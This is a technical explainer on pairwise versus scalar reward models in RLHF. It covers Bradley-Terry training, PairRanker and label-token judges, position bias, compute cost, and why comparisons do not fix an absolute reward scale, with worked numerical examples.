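# Pairwise reward models that compare two answers: design, order dependence and cost

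## Background: judging answers by score and by comparison

A reward model is a neural network used in place of a human judge while developers train or run a language model. The more common kind, the scalar reward model, takes a prompt and a single answer and outputs a numerical score. A pairwise reward model takes a prompt and two answers together and outputs the probability that the first answer is better than the second. The two kinds serve much the same purpose and are usually trained on the same data.

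Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next piece of a text, which alone does not make it answer questions well, so developers also need a way to judge its answers. For a sum or a programming exercise, they can check the answer with a program and train on the result, but nobody can write such a program for "make this letter sound less angry". In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert says the basic reason for collecting preferences is that no one can write down a loss function (the formula that training minimises) for what people want from an answer. Developers instead gather judgments on sample answers, train a network to predict those judgments, and optimise the language model against the network. When the last step uses reinforcement learning, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

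### Why the data are comparisons

Developers can ask a rater to score each answer out of ten, but they mostly show the rater two answers and ask which is better. According to Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, raters struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options. Raters also use the scale differently. One may give a 7 where another gives a 5, even when both would rank the same answer first, and a network trained on the raw scores has to fit these differences as well as the raters' judgments. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, raise this objection to training on ratings, though they allow that ratings can work where data are plentiful and consistent annotation is cheap. *IRPM* (2026), a paper on training judges, gives the higher cost of scoring answers one by one as a reason to learn from pairs.

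Lambert adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both people and language models. Raters can therefore give useful labels to answers they could not have written.

### What one preference record contains

A preference record has a prompt, two answers and a label. Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies his book. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer attributes the color to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. The other mentions light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the Rayleigh answer, so the record labels it "chosen" and the other "rejected".

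Many interfaces for collecting comparisons ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer. Some offer a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so the rater has to favor one answer. Developers usually reduce these grades to binary labels before training the reward model, which discards the strength of the preference. Meta's Llama 2 team kept that information by adding a margin to the loss that was larger for stronger preferences. The Llama 3 team removed the margin after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

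The label is relative, so an answer can win because the other one was worse, and the record does not show how good the winner is. Both answers in a record may be wrong, as Lambert points out, but a model can still learn something from them if the pair is well labelled.

Some labels come from paid annotators, and Lambert estimates that a small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000. Others come from language models that judge answers under written instructions. In some domains, developers can label pairs by a rule. They can pair a correct solution to a maths problem with an incorrect one, or ask a model for a text "in all lowercase" and pair the result with a text from the same model without that constraint. Wu (2025), in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, groups the non-human sources together as automated feedback and says that they scale well but may reduce the quality of the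 result. Outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI labels for the latest commercial models.

### What developers use the trained judge for

The simplest use of a judge is to choose among samples. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers to one prompt and the system returns the one the judge ranks highest. This leaves the model unchanged, but developers can also fine-tune it on the winning answers from many prompts, a method called rejection sampling.

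A judge can also label new pairs, so human raters aren't needed each time the model changes. Dong and colleagues sample several answers per prompt from the current model, rank them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst as preference data for the next round of training.

Finally, the judge can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, and the judge's output becomes the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-reward answers more likely. Unlike the reward in a game such as chess, which is fixed by the rules, the reward in RLHF is a learned estimate of human preference, so developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

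Some methods need no judge, because the preference pairs that train a reward model can also train the policy directly. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach. Judges are still used, including ones that take two answers at once. The technical reports on two recent language models, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), both describe using such a judge for RLHF. It is a large language model that takes two candidate responses, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks the two.

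### Two input formats

The two kinds of judge differ in how many answers the network takes as input at once. A scalar reward model computes a score r(x, a) from a prompt x and a single answer a. In the usual design, which Xiao and Zhu describe, a language model processes the prompt and answer as one sequence, and a final linear layer converts the internal vector at the last position into a number. Because the score does not depend on any other answer, it can be stored and reused in any later comparison on the same prompt.

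A pairwise model takes a prompt x and two answers, a and b, and computes the probability that a beats b. PairRM, a small model from 2023, is an early example. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), another survey, defines the pairwise output as the preferred candidate, but most of these networks can also give a probability, which is the model's confidence. A confidence of 0.9 for a over b doesn't determine how a compares with a third answer c, so that comparison requires another run of the network.

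Suppose two answers to a maths problem are identical until the fourth line, where one contains an error. A pairwise reward model takes both answers as input, so it can compare the fourth lines directly. A scalar reward model scores each answer separately and has to detect the error without the other answer as a reference. However, its score for an answer does not change with the answer it is compared against.

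### The Bradley-Terry model

If the labels are comparisons and the scalar reward model outputs a number for one answer, something has to connect the two. The standard connection is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that an item wins a comparison with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths combined. Taking the strength of an answer to be the exponential of its score gives:

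P(a beats b given x) = exp(r(x, a)) / (exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, a)) leaves a formula that depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(a beats b given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))))

If a scores 2.0 and b scores 1.2, the difference is 0.8, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.69 that a wins. Scores of 102.0 and 101.2 would give the same probability, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the differences. The zero point of a scalar reward model is therefore arbitrary as far as the preference data are concerned.

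During training, the network scores the chosen and rejected answers separately, and the formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is about 0.37 if the rater chose a, and about 1.17 if the rater chose b, which the model had given a probability of only 0.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss, which pushes the scores of chosen answers up relative to the scores of rejected ones.

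The word "pairwise" can be confusing here because Bradley-Terry training uses pairs too. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes the Bradley-Terry reward model as one that trains on pairwise preference data and outputs scalar rewards for answers one at a time. A pairwise model in the sense used above learns from the same data, but as an ordinary classifier that takes both answers together and predicts whether the first or second is preferred. Dong and colleagues trained one model of each kind from the same starting model on the same mixture of data, so the two kinds need not differ in their training data. Unlike the pairwise model, the scalar reward model has to express every preference as a gap between two separately computed scores.

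### What the restriction guarantees

The consequences are easier to state in log-odds, defined for a probability p as log(p/(1−p)), with the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of zero, meaning no preference; 0.69 gives about 0.8; and 0.31 gives about −0.8. Changing the sign reverses the preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between the two scores, so a score difference of 0.8 gives log-odds of 0.8.

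Antisymmetry means that swapping the two answers turns a probability p into 1−p, or log-odds s into −s. If a beats b with probability 0.69, then b should beat a with probability 0.31. A scalar reward model always meets this requirement because it compares answers by subtracting their scores. If a scores 2.0 and b scores 1.2, swapping them only changes the sign of the difference. A plain pairwise model has no such guarantee. It might put the probability that a wins at 0.70 when a comes first, but the probability that b wins at 0.45 when b comes first, instead of the 0.30 needed for antisymmetry. Position bias is the part of the model's judgment that depends on which answer comes first.

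Transitivity requires that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Scores also guarantee this, because they put all the answers in a single order. With the earlier scores of 2.0 for A and 1.2 for B, and a score of 0.7 for C, A ranks first, B second and C third. The Bradley-Terry model guarantees something stronger, which is that the log-odds add up. A leads B by 0.8 and B leads C by 0.5, so A must lead C by 1.3, which gives A a probability of about 0.79 of beating C. A judge could be transitive without its log-odds adding up in this way.

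A cycle is a set of preferences in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. A rater comparing language-model answers can produce one by picking whichever answer wins on at least two of accuracy, clarity and brevity. For example, three answers might rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on clarity; and C, A, B on brevity. Then A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. No assignment of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than itself.

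In *Lecture 8*, Lambert traces the case for a single score to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that preferences can be represented by one utility function if they satisfy a few axioms, including transitivity. He thinks human preferences break most of these axioms in practice and can become intransitive when the choices are complex. Even so, he treats the Bradley-Terry model as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

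### Three positions

One approach is to compare answers jointly. Its advocates accept a judge that can only evaluate pairs, because they expect it to detect differences that separate scoring would miss. Another is to score each answer alone. Wu calls this the most widely used pattern in reward models, and it gives every answer a number that other software can sort, store or feed to a training algorithm. The third approach is to embed each answer as a vector. The network processes each answer by itself, as a scalar reward model does, but outputs a list of numbers, and a fixed formula combines two such lists into a preference. With a suitable formula, the preferences are antisymmetric and can still be cyclic.

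Order dependence is an inherent risk for a network that reads the answers in sequence, but it does not arise when the network processes each answer separately. One point of disagreement is how far training or averaging can remove it, and with what tradeoffs.

The two methods also differ in accuracy, which depends a good deal on what is counted. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, uses two common measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the judge favours the preferred answer. Best-of-n accuracy, which uses four candidates in this benchmark, is the share of items in which the judge ranks the preferred answer above all three others, so one mistake fails the whole item. A judge that got each comparison right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get only about 73% of these items right.

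This report measures compute in forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the network on one input. Scoring eight answers with a scalar reward model takes eight forward passes, as does embedding them. A pairwise model needs one forward pass per comparison, and the number of possible comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of answers.

Finally, the methods differ in how they provide a reward for reinforcement learning, which needs a number for each answer the policy writes. A scalar reward model outputs this number directly, though its zero point is arbitrary. A pairwise model or a vector embedding needs a further rule to produce one. For instance, the reward can be an answer's win rate, which is its average probability of beating the other answers in a stated set, but it then depends on which answers are in the set.

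## How a network that compares two answers is built and trained

The argument for comparing answers jointly starts from how similar good answers can be. In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) wanted to pick the best answer to each prompt from the outputs of 11 open-source language models. No single model was good enough to rely on, since even Vicuna, which ranked first most often, did so on only about 21% of prompts. They therefore needed a ranker that could choose separately for each prompt, often between answers of nearly equal quality. They argue that two short replies may differ by a few words and still differ a lot in helpfulness or harmfulness.

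They make this argument against earlier rankers, including the reward model behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. That model trains on pairs but scores each answer separately, so if two answers differ by one word, it can rank one above the other only if that word changes the score.

If every answer had a fixed quality that all raters agreed on, a good enough scalar reward model could rank the answers correctly, and seeing the second answer would only make the ranking easier to learn.

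*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) makes a different argument, that scores can't represent every set of preferences. It defines a preference as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to another, given the prompt. A network that outputs this probability directly doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption, which can fail even when every rater ranks the answers consistently. Suppose 90% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 10% rank them in reverse. A then beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each with probability 0.9. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A beating C must equal the sum of the log-odds for the other two pairs. Those are about 2.2 each, which add up to 4.4, so A would have to beat C with probability 0.99. No set of scores reproduces all three probabilities, but a pairwise model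 can output 0.9 for each pair. Scores can still get the order right in this example, but not when preferences form a cycle.

### PairRanker's input and output

Jiang and colleagues built their network, PairRanker, on DeBERTa, an encoder with about 400 million parameters. An encoder turns text into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one), and does not generate text.

PairRanker first joins the prompt and the two answers into a single sequence, with each part preceded by its own special marker token. These markers separate the parts and give the network a fixed place to collect information about each one.

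The sequence then passes through the encoder's attention layers. In each layer, the network updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of the other tokens' vectors, and it computes the weights from the tokens' content. Because both answers are in the same sequence, a word in one answer can affect the vector of a word in the other. If one answer puts a meeting on Tuesday and the other on Thursday, the vector for each day can take in information from the other day's vector and from the part of the prompt that gives the date.

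After the last layer, PairRanker keeps only the three vectors at the markers. It joins the prompt's vector to the first answer's vector and passes the result through a small output head, a multi-layer perceptron, to get a score. It scores the second answer the same way. If developers train the network on several measures of quality at once, the head outputs one number per measure and PairRanker averages them.

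One run on the pair (a, b) thus produces two scores, s_a and s_b, and the confidence that a is better is their difference:

s(a, b) = s_a − s_b

A positive result favours a, and a negative one favours b. These scores are specific to the pair, although the formula looks like the subtraction in a scalar reward model. The vector at a's marker contains information about b, so a might score 1.0 against one answer and −0.3 against another. A score from one comparison therefore shouldn't be stored for use in others.

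### PairRanker's labels and loss

Jiang and colleagues labelled the original training pairs with an automatic measure instead of human raters. They collected 100,000 training prompts with reference answers, most written by ChatGPT or GPT-4, and ran the 11 language models on every prompt. They then decided which of two answers was better using BARTScore, which measures how well an answer matches the reference. Of the five automatic measures they compared, BARTScore agreed best with ChatGPT's rankings. The network was trained to predict which of two answers was closer to the reference, without receiving the reference itself.

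Eleven answers make 55 pairs, and adding the reference answer during training raises that to 66. Over 100,000 prompts, that would be 6.6 million pairs. Jiang and colleagues sampled from these and found that five pairs per prompt, or half a million in total, were enough for decent results.

They also shuffled the order of the two answers within each training pair. A transformer encodes each token's position, so (a, b) and (b, a) are different inputs, and the network can give inconsistent verdicts on them. Shuffling does not guarantee that the two verdicts agree, but it makes the better answer equally likely to come first or second, so favouring one position does not help in training.

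The paper gives this loss for one pair and one measure of quality:

loss = −z_a log σ(s_a) − z_b log σ(s_b)

σ is the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the label favours a, z_a is 1 and z_b is 0, and these values are swapped if it favours b. For example, if the scores are 1.0 for a and −0.5 for b, and the label favours a, the second term is zero and the loss is −log σ(1.0), or about 0.31.

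The formula is a little odd because nothing in it pushes the loser's score down. A network could bring the loss close to zero by giving every answer an enormous score, which would make it useless for ranking. PairRanker did learn to rank, so the formula is probably shorthand for the usual binary cross-entropy, which also penalises a high score for the loser. In the example, the loser would add −log(1 − σ(−0.5)), or about 0.47, for a total loss of 0.79.

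If Jiang and colleagues used the full version, then at the best possible fit s_a equals the log-odds that a wins, and s_b equals the log-odds that b wins, which is −s_a. The difference s_a − s_b is therefore twice the log-odds that a wins. The doubling doesn't change which answer scores higher, but the difference has to be halved before applying the sigmoid to get a probability.

PairRM, the version released in November 2023, has the same basic design. LLM-Blender's *PairRM* (2023) lists six training datasets, including Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness and a set of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. With these labels, the model's confidence is closer to a prediction of what people prefer than to a guess about a reference answer.

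LLM-Blender's example code sets a default limit of 1,224 tokens for the prompt and 412 for each answer, for a total of 2,048. An answer of 412 tokens is roughly 300 English words, so two long essays would not fit, and an error near the end of one could be left out of the comparison. Scalar reward models also have input limits, but a pairwise model has to fit two answers into the same space.

### A language model that outputs "A" or "B"

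A second design needs no new output head. A language model already outputs a probability for every possible next token, so developers can phrase the comparison as a question with a one-token answer. RLHFlow, the project that released Dong and colleagues' pairwise model, credits the idea to *SLiC-HF*, a 2023 Google paper by Zhao, Joshi and colleagues.

Dong and colleagues write each comparison as one text, with the prompt after the label [CONTEXT], the first answer after [RESPONSE A] and the second after [RESPONSE B]. The target is the token "A" if the rater preferred the first answer and "B" if they preferred the second. They randomise the order of the answers and fine-tune the language model on these texts as on any other instruction with a known reply.

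They started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, about 20 times the size of PairRanker, and trained it for one epoch (one pass through the data) at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. They also trained their scalar reward model for one epoch, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶.

The two designs differ in where they can compare the answers. DeBERTa's attention runs in both directions, so each answer can affect the other's vectors. In Llama, a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the network processes the first answer without any information from the second, while the second answer's tokens can draw on all of the first. The verdict comes at the final position, which can draw on the whole input.

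A language model has the advantage of being able to give some kind of verdict before any training on preferences. Munos and colleagues suggest starting by asking a language model which of two numbered answers it prefers, then refining it on human comparisons. Training still helps, since a prompted but untrained model was less accurate in tests by Dong and colleagues. They also mention that the input could include a detailed rubric, which they left for future work. The only obvious place for a rubric in PairRanker's format is the prompt itself.

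To read off the confidence, let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens "A" and "B". They do not quite add up to 1, because every other token in the vocabulary gets a little probability too. Dong and colleagues therefore use the share that goes to "A":

P(a beats b given x) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

The model computes each token's probability from a raw output called a logit. It takes the exponential of the logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary. That sum is the same for both tokens, so it cancels out:

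P(a beats b given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(l_A − l_B)))

The log-odds are the difference between the two logits, l_A − l_B, and take one forward pass to compute. RLHFlow's example code runs the model once in each order and averages the two probabilities, which doubles the computation. The code also has a temperature setting that divides the logits. A temperature of 2 would halve the log-odds and move the probability towards 0.5, but it wouldn't change which answer has the higher probability in a single run.

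### One training example in numbers

Suppose the prompt is "How many miles are in 5 kilometres?" Answer a is about 3.1, which is right, and answer b is about 3.8. The rater prefers a, which happens to come first, so the target is "A".

Suppose the logits at the final position are 6.0 for "A" and 4.8 for "B", and the exponentials for all other tokens sum to 20. The exponentials for "A" and "B" are about 403.4 and 121.5, so the total is about 544.9. Dividing by this total gives p_A = 0.740 and p_B = 0.223, with 0.037 left for the rest of the vocabulary.

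With "A" as the target, the training loss is −log 0.740, or about 0.30. If the rater had preferred b, the loss would have been −log 0.223, or about 1.50. The confidence is 0.740 / 0.963 = 0.77, which is slightly higher than p_A because it leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. The log-odds are 6.0 − 4.8 = 1.2, and the sigmoid of 1.2 is also 0.77.

The loss also determines how strongly training raises or lowers each logit. The gradient for the target token's logit is the token's probability minus 1, and for every other token it is just the probability. Here the target is "A", so the gradients are −0.260 for "A" and 0.223 for "B". Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit for "A" and lowers the one for "B". If the target had been "B", the gradients would have been −0.777 for "B" and 0.740 for "A", about three times as large and in the opposite direction. Training adjusts the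 logits by changing the network's weights, so each correction also changes the verdicts on other pairs.

Apart from the small probability assigned to other tokens, this is the same loss as for a scalar reward model, with l_A − l_B in place of the difference between two scores. But both logits depend on the entire input, and the logit for "A" is not a score for answer a, because "A" refers to the other answer if the two swap places.

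### What the confidence converges to

Raters disagree, so the same pair can carry different labels. Suppose a fraction q of raters prefer a to b, and the model outputs probability p. Its average loss on that pair is:

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The derivative with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this point is the minimum.

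If 70% of raters prefer answer a, an output of 0.7 gives the lowest average loss, about 0.61. An output of 0.5 gives 0.69, 0.9 gives 0.76 and 0.99 gives 1.39, so an overconfident output can have a higher loss than one that favors neither answer. Even the lowest loss is well above zero, because no single output can match raters who disagree.

A network with unlimited capacity could set its output separately for every combination of prompt, first answer and second answer. With unlimited data, the labels for each combination that occurs would appear in their true proportions. The overall loss would then be lowest when every output equals the true preference probability. Munos and colleagues state this result for their preference model. It also holds for the label-token design, where the best fit puts no probability on tokens other than "A" and "B".

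The meaning of "true preference probability" depends on the source of the labels. If the labels are votes from a pool of raters, it is the share of raters who would choose a. With PairRanker's original labels, it is the probability that a would be closer to the unseen reference. If another language model provides the labels, it is the probability that this model would choose a, including the effect of any biases it has.

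Actual training is far from the ideal case. Many datasets contain a single label for each pair, so a target such as 0.7 never appears in the data. The network has to learn that number from similar pairs, some with one label and some with the other. A large network that trains on the same records many times can memorise the labels and push its outputs towards 0 and 1. Training for a single epoch, as Dong and colleagues did, makes this less likely.

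### Dependence on the policy that wrote the training answers

Munos and colleagues base a second argument for pairwise models on this minimum. In the ideal case, the best output for a pair depends only on the prompt and the two answers, not on how often the pair appears in the training data, provided it appears at all. The best scalar reward model lacks this property whenever preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model.

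The earlier example shows why. All three probabilities are 0.9, and no scores can match them, so training can only approximate them. If the policy writes A, B and C equally often, the best fit scores A 1.63 above B and B 1.63 above C. These scores imply that A beats B with probability 0.84 and C with probability 0.96. Both probabilities are wrong, but their average is the correct 0.9. Munos and colleagues prove that, in general, the best-fitting scores give each answer the correct average win rate against the policy that generated the data, even when they get individual comparisons wrong.

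Now suppose the policy improves and almost stops writing C. Comparisons between A and B then dominate the data, so the best compromise fits them almost exactly. The gap between A and B widens to about 2.20, which gives the correct probability of 0.9, while B's lead over C shrinks to about 1.54. The scores of A and B moved apart because C became rare, even though no rater changed their mind about A or B. Munos and colleagues attribute this to a scalar reward model implicitly comparing its one input with the answers it was trained on.

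This matters when developers repeatedly collect comparisons, train a judge and update the policy, since each round changes the mix of answers. Munos and colleagues conclude that developers must completely retrain a scalar reward model after such a shift but can keep a pairwise model and add the new data to it.

This argument has two limits, though. If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the best scores recover them exactly, so the mix of answers does not matter for the scalar reward model either. The theorem also does not cover answers that never occur in the data, because the loss has no term for them. Suppose a policy learns to add invented citations, and no training pair contained any. A pairwise model may favour the answer with the citations because it resembles well-sourced answers from the training set, and more capacity would not fix that.

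A finite network also does worse on combinations that are merely rare. Munos and colleagues accept this, and note that the quality of the approximation depends on how much data there is in that region. They call the lower dependence on the policy their "general expectation". A pairwise model avoids the shifting compromise between scores that do not fit, but like a scalar reward model it can fail on unfamiliar answers. The size of each effect has to be measured, because the theorem does not determine it.

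### Judges that write their reasoning first

The label-token model must reach its verdict in one forward pass. This is a tight limit for tasks such as judging long proofs, where the judge may need to redo several steps to find which answer went wrong. Some newer judges write out an analysis before giving a verdict. One is PairJudge RM, a 7.6-billion-parameter model from January 2025 that was fine-tuned from Qwen 2.5. It compares candidate solutions to maths problems using chain-of-thought reasoning, meaning intermediate steps written out as text, according to *PairJudge RM* (2025), a page by Featherless, a company that hosts such models. The judge in the two Nemotron reports has the same general design.

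The input can stay the same, but the network now writes a whole text, which takes one step per token. An analysis of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 steps, while the label-token model takes one. The judge can use these steps to recompute a sum or check a particular line of each solution, then use the results as it writes the rest. People can also check the analysis for mistakes, though a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the verdict depended on it.

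Training is more complicated because a preference record contains a verdict but no analysis. Developers can have a stronger model write analyses, discard those that end in the wrong verdict, and fine-tune the judge on the rest. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes its own analysis and is rewarded when its verdict matches the label.

The confidence is harder to obtain as well. Developers can still compute p_A / (p_A + p_B) at the point where the judge gives its verdict, but this number now depends on the analysis that comes before it. If the analysis ends by stating that the second solution contains an arithmetic error, p_A will be close to 1, even if another sample from the same judge would have found an error in the first solution instead. The confidence that corresponds to the earlier definition is an average over all the analyses the judge might write:

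P(a beats b given x) = average over analyses t of P("A" given x, a, b, t)

Nobody can compute this average exactly, but developers can estimate it by running the judge several times and counting verdicts. If six of eight runs favour a, the estimate is 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.15. So eight full analyses measure the judge's confidence less precisely than one forward pass measures the label-token model's confidence. If the judge writes a numerical score for each answer, developers can use the gap between the two scores instead, which takes less compute, but no fixed rule converts that gap into a probability.

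Reinforcement learning can also change what the vote share means. Suppose again that 70% of raters prefer a, and that the judge earns a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label of a randomly chosen rater and 0 otherwise. If it chooses a with probability v, its expected reward is:

0.7v + 0.3(1 − v) = 0.3 + 0.4v

When 70% of raters prefer answer a, a judge that chooses a 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.58, and one that always chooses a gets 0.70. This reward therefore pushes the judge towards giving the same verdict every time, whereas cross-entropy would push its output towards 0.7. This loses nothing on a maths problem with one right and one wrong solution, because the true probability is 0 or 1. But when raters are split over which of two letters sounds less angry, eight out of eight votes from the judge could reflect a preference held by 70% of raters or by 99%.

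## The case for scoring each answer alone, and why a comparison is not an absolute reward

A scalar reward model gives each answer its own score. Besides storing and sorting these scores, a developer can average them over a test set, subtract a penalty for length, or discard answers below a cutoff. Most of these operations need an extra step with a pairwise model, because each of its outputs compares two answers.

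### Why Dong and colleagues ranked answers with the scalar model

Dong and colleagues had trained both a scalar and a pairwise reward model, and they used the scalar one to pick the best and worst of several sampled answers to each prompt. Their first reason was that the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of answers. Their second was that the policies in their early experiments had drifted towards long answers, and a length penalty is easy to subtract from a score.

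The third reason was that Dong and colleagues thought the scalar model might already be accurate enough for their purpose. On RewardBench, a 2024 test in which the judge has to prefer the better of two answers, their two models were within two points of each other on ordinary chat, difficult chat and safety. The pairwise model did much better on reasoning, which covers maths and code, scoring 94.7 against the scalar model's 86.4. They left a fuller comparison to future work.

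Their length penalty shows how easily a score combines with other terms:

penalised score = r(x, a) − λ|a|

Here |a| is the number of characters in the answer, and they set λ to 0.001, so an extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by one point. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if an answer is 1,000 characters longer than another and would beat it with probability 0.73 without the penalty, the penalty reduces that probability to 0.5.

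The policy that Dong and colleagues trained with this penalty wrote answers 42% shorter on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 31.3% to 38.1%, but its win rate on Arena-Hard, which had no length correction, fell from 29.1% to 22.1%. They suggest that Arena-Hard needs a length correction too, which is plausible, but the penalty may also have removed some useful text.

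A pairwise model can use the same penalty, because subtracting λ(|a| − |b|) from the log-odds of a over b changes that comparison exactly as penalising the two scores would. So the second reason is mostly about convenience, and the argument about compute is stronger.

### What a confidence of 0.6 leaves out

A pairwise model can give a confidence of 0.6 to one of two excellent answers or to one of two terrible ones. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) includes an example with two wrong answers in its instructions to annotators. The prompt asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco. One answer is 8pm and the other 10pm, but the correct answer is 4am or 5am the next day, depending on daylight saving time.

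Wang and colleagues let annotators mark such a pair "Neither response is valid" but left those judgments out of the preference data. A pairwise model trained on the rest would still have to output a probability that one wrong time is better than the other. If that probability were 0.6 for 8pm and a developer used it as a reward, this wrong answer would get the same reward as a very good answer preferred over another very good one with probability 0.6.

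Comparisons alone cannot determine an answer's absolute quality, even with more data or a better network. Suppose every answer has a true quality and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The first of two answers then wins with probability 0.6 whether their qualities are 2.0 and 1.6 or −8.0 and −8.4.

A developer cannot calculate an answer's absolute quality from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, even if every comparison is accurate. Adding the same amount k to the quality of every answer leaves all the comparisons unchanged, so any number calculated from them alone also stays the same, although each answer's absolute quality has changed by k.

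### The condition for a single score

Comparisons can still determine relative scores, as long as they are consistent with each other. The exact condition is simple. Fix a prompt, and let s(a, b) be the log-odds that a beats b. A single score r with s(a, b) = r(a) − r(b) for every pair exists if and only if

s(a, b) + s(b, c) + s(c, a) = 0

for every triple of answers, including triples that contain the same answer more than once.

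One direction is easy to prove. If the log-odds are differences between scores, their sum is r(a) − r(b) + r(b) − r(c) + r(c) − r(a) = 0.

For the other direction, suppose that every triple sums to zero. Taking the same answer three times gives 3s(a, a) = 0, so an answer ties with itself. The triple a, b, a then gives s(a, b) + s(b, a) = 0, which is antisymmetry. Now pick any answer c as a reference and define the score of each answer as its log-odds against c, so that r(a) = s(a, c). The triple condition gives

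s(a, b) = −s(b, c) − s(c, a) = s(a, c) − s(b, c) = r(a) − r(b)

which is what the proof needed. A different reference answer would add the same constant to every score and leave the differences alone.

A plain pairwise model has no reason to satisfy this condition exactly. Suppose its log-odds are antisymmetric, with s(a, b) = 0.8, s(b, c) = 0.5 and s(a, c) = 0.6. There is no cycle, since a beats both of the others and b beats c. But the triple sum is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.7, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons. If a developer uses log-odds against a reference answer as scores anyway, the results depend on the reference:

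| Source of the lead | a over b | b over c | a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Scores measured against a | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Scores measured against b | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Scores measured against c | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If the answers are scored by comparing each with c, a leads b by only 0.1 (a probability of 0.52), whereas a direct comparison gives a lead of 0.8 (0.69). Scoring against a is worse, because it ranks c above b even though b beats c directly. A developer could instead choose the scores that minimise the total squared error, but they would still miss each of the three log-odds by about 0.23.

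Scoring each answer alone can make predicted preferences fragile. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, prove that in any model based on score differences, two of the preferences among three answers determine the third. They also show that when those two are close to 0 or 1, small changes in them can change the third sharply. In their example, a beats c with probability 0.99 in the data, and c beats b with probability 0.02. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that a beats b with probability 0.67.

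Suppose training gets the first probability wrong by 1%. If the model learns 0.9801 instead of 0.99, the implied probability that a beats b drops to 0.50. If it learns 0.9999, the implied probability rises to 0.995 (the paper prints 0.96, but its formula gives 0.995). A pairwise model compares a and b directly, so an error in the other two comparisons need not affect its result.

### Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero either

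Defenders of pairwise models can reply that the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary too. It can even differ for every prompt, because each preference record compares two answers to the same prompt. A model could add 50 to its score for every answer about cooking and subtract 50 from its score for every answer about tax without changing its loss on the preference data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls a reward model a proxy trained from comparisons, "not an absolute measurement device".

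The best Bradley-Terry model that Wang and colleagues trained scored the answers in RewardBench between −33.5 and about 2.7. An answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one in its pair. A developer who discarded every answer below −15 would lose many good answers to some prompts and keep many bad answers to others.

I think the reply is right about the zero point, but it only removes some of the advantages of a scalar model.

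A developer can still store and sort the scores of answers to the same prompt, and subtract a length penalty from them. Comparing two language models by their average scores also works if both answer the same prompts, because each prompt's constant appears in both averages and cancels. Using a fixed cutoff across prompts or comparing averages from different sets of prompts does not work.

### What does fix the scale

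A scale needs labels that apply to a single answer. If annotators rate each answer from 0 to 4, developers can train a scalar model by regression, which minimises the squared difference between the model's output and the rating. Adding 50 to every score would then greatly increase the loss. For maths, developers can use correctness labels. A network trained to predict whether one solution is right outputs a probability that, if well calibrated, has the same meaning for every prompt. With labels like these, both wrong Singapore times would get a 0.

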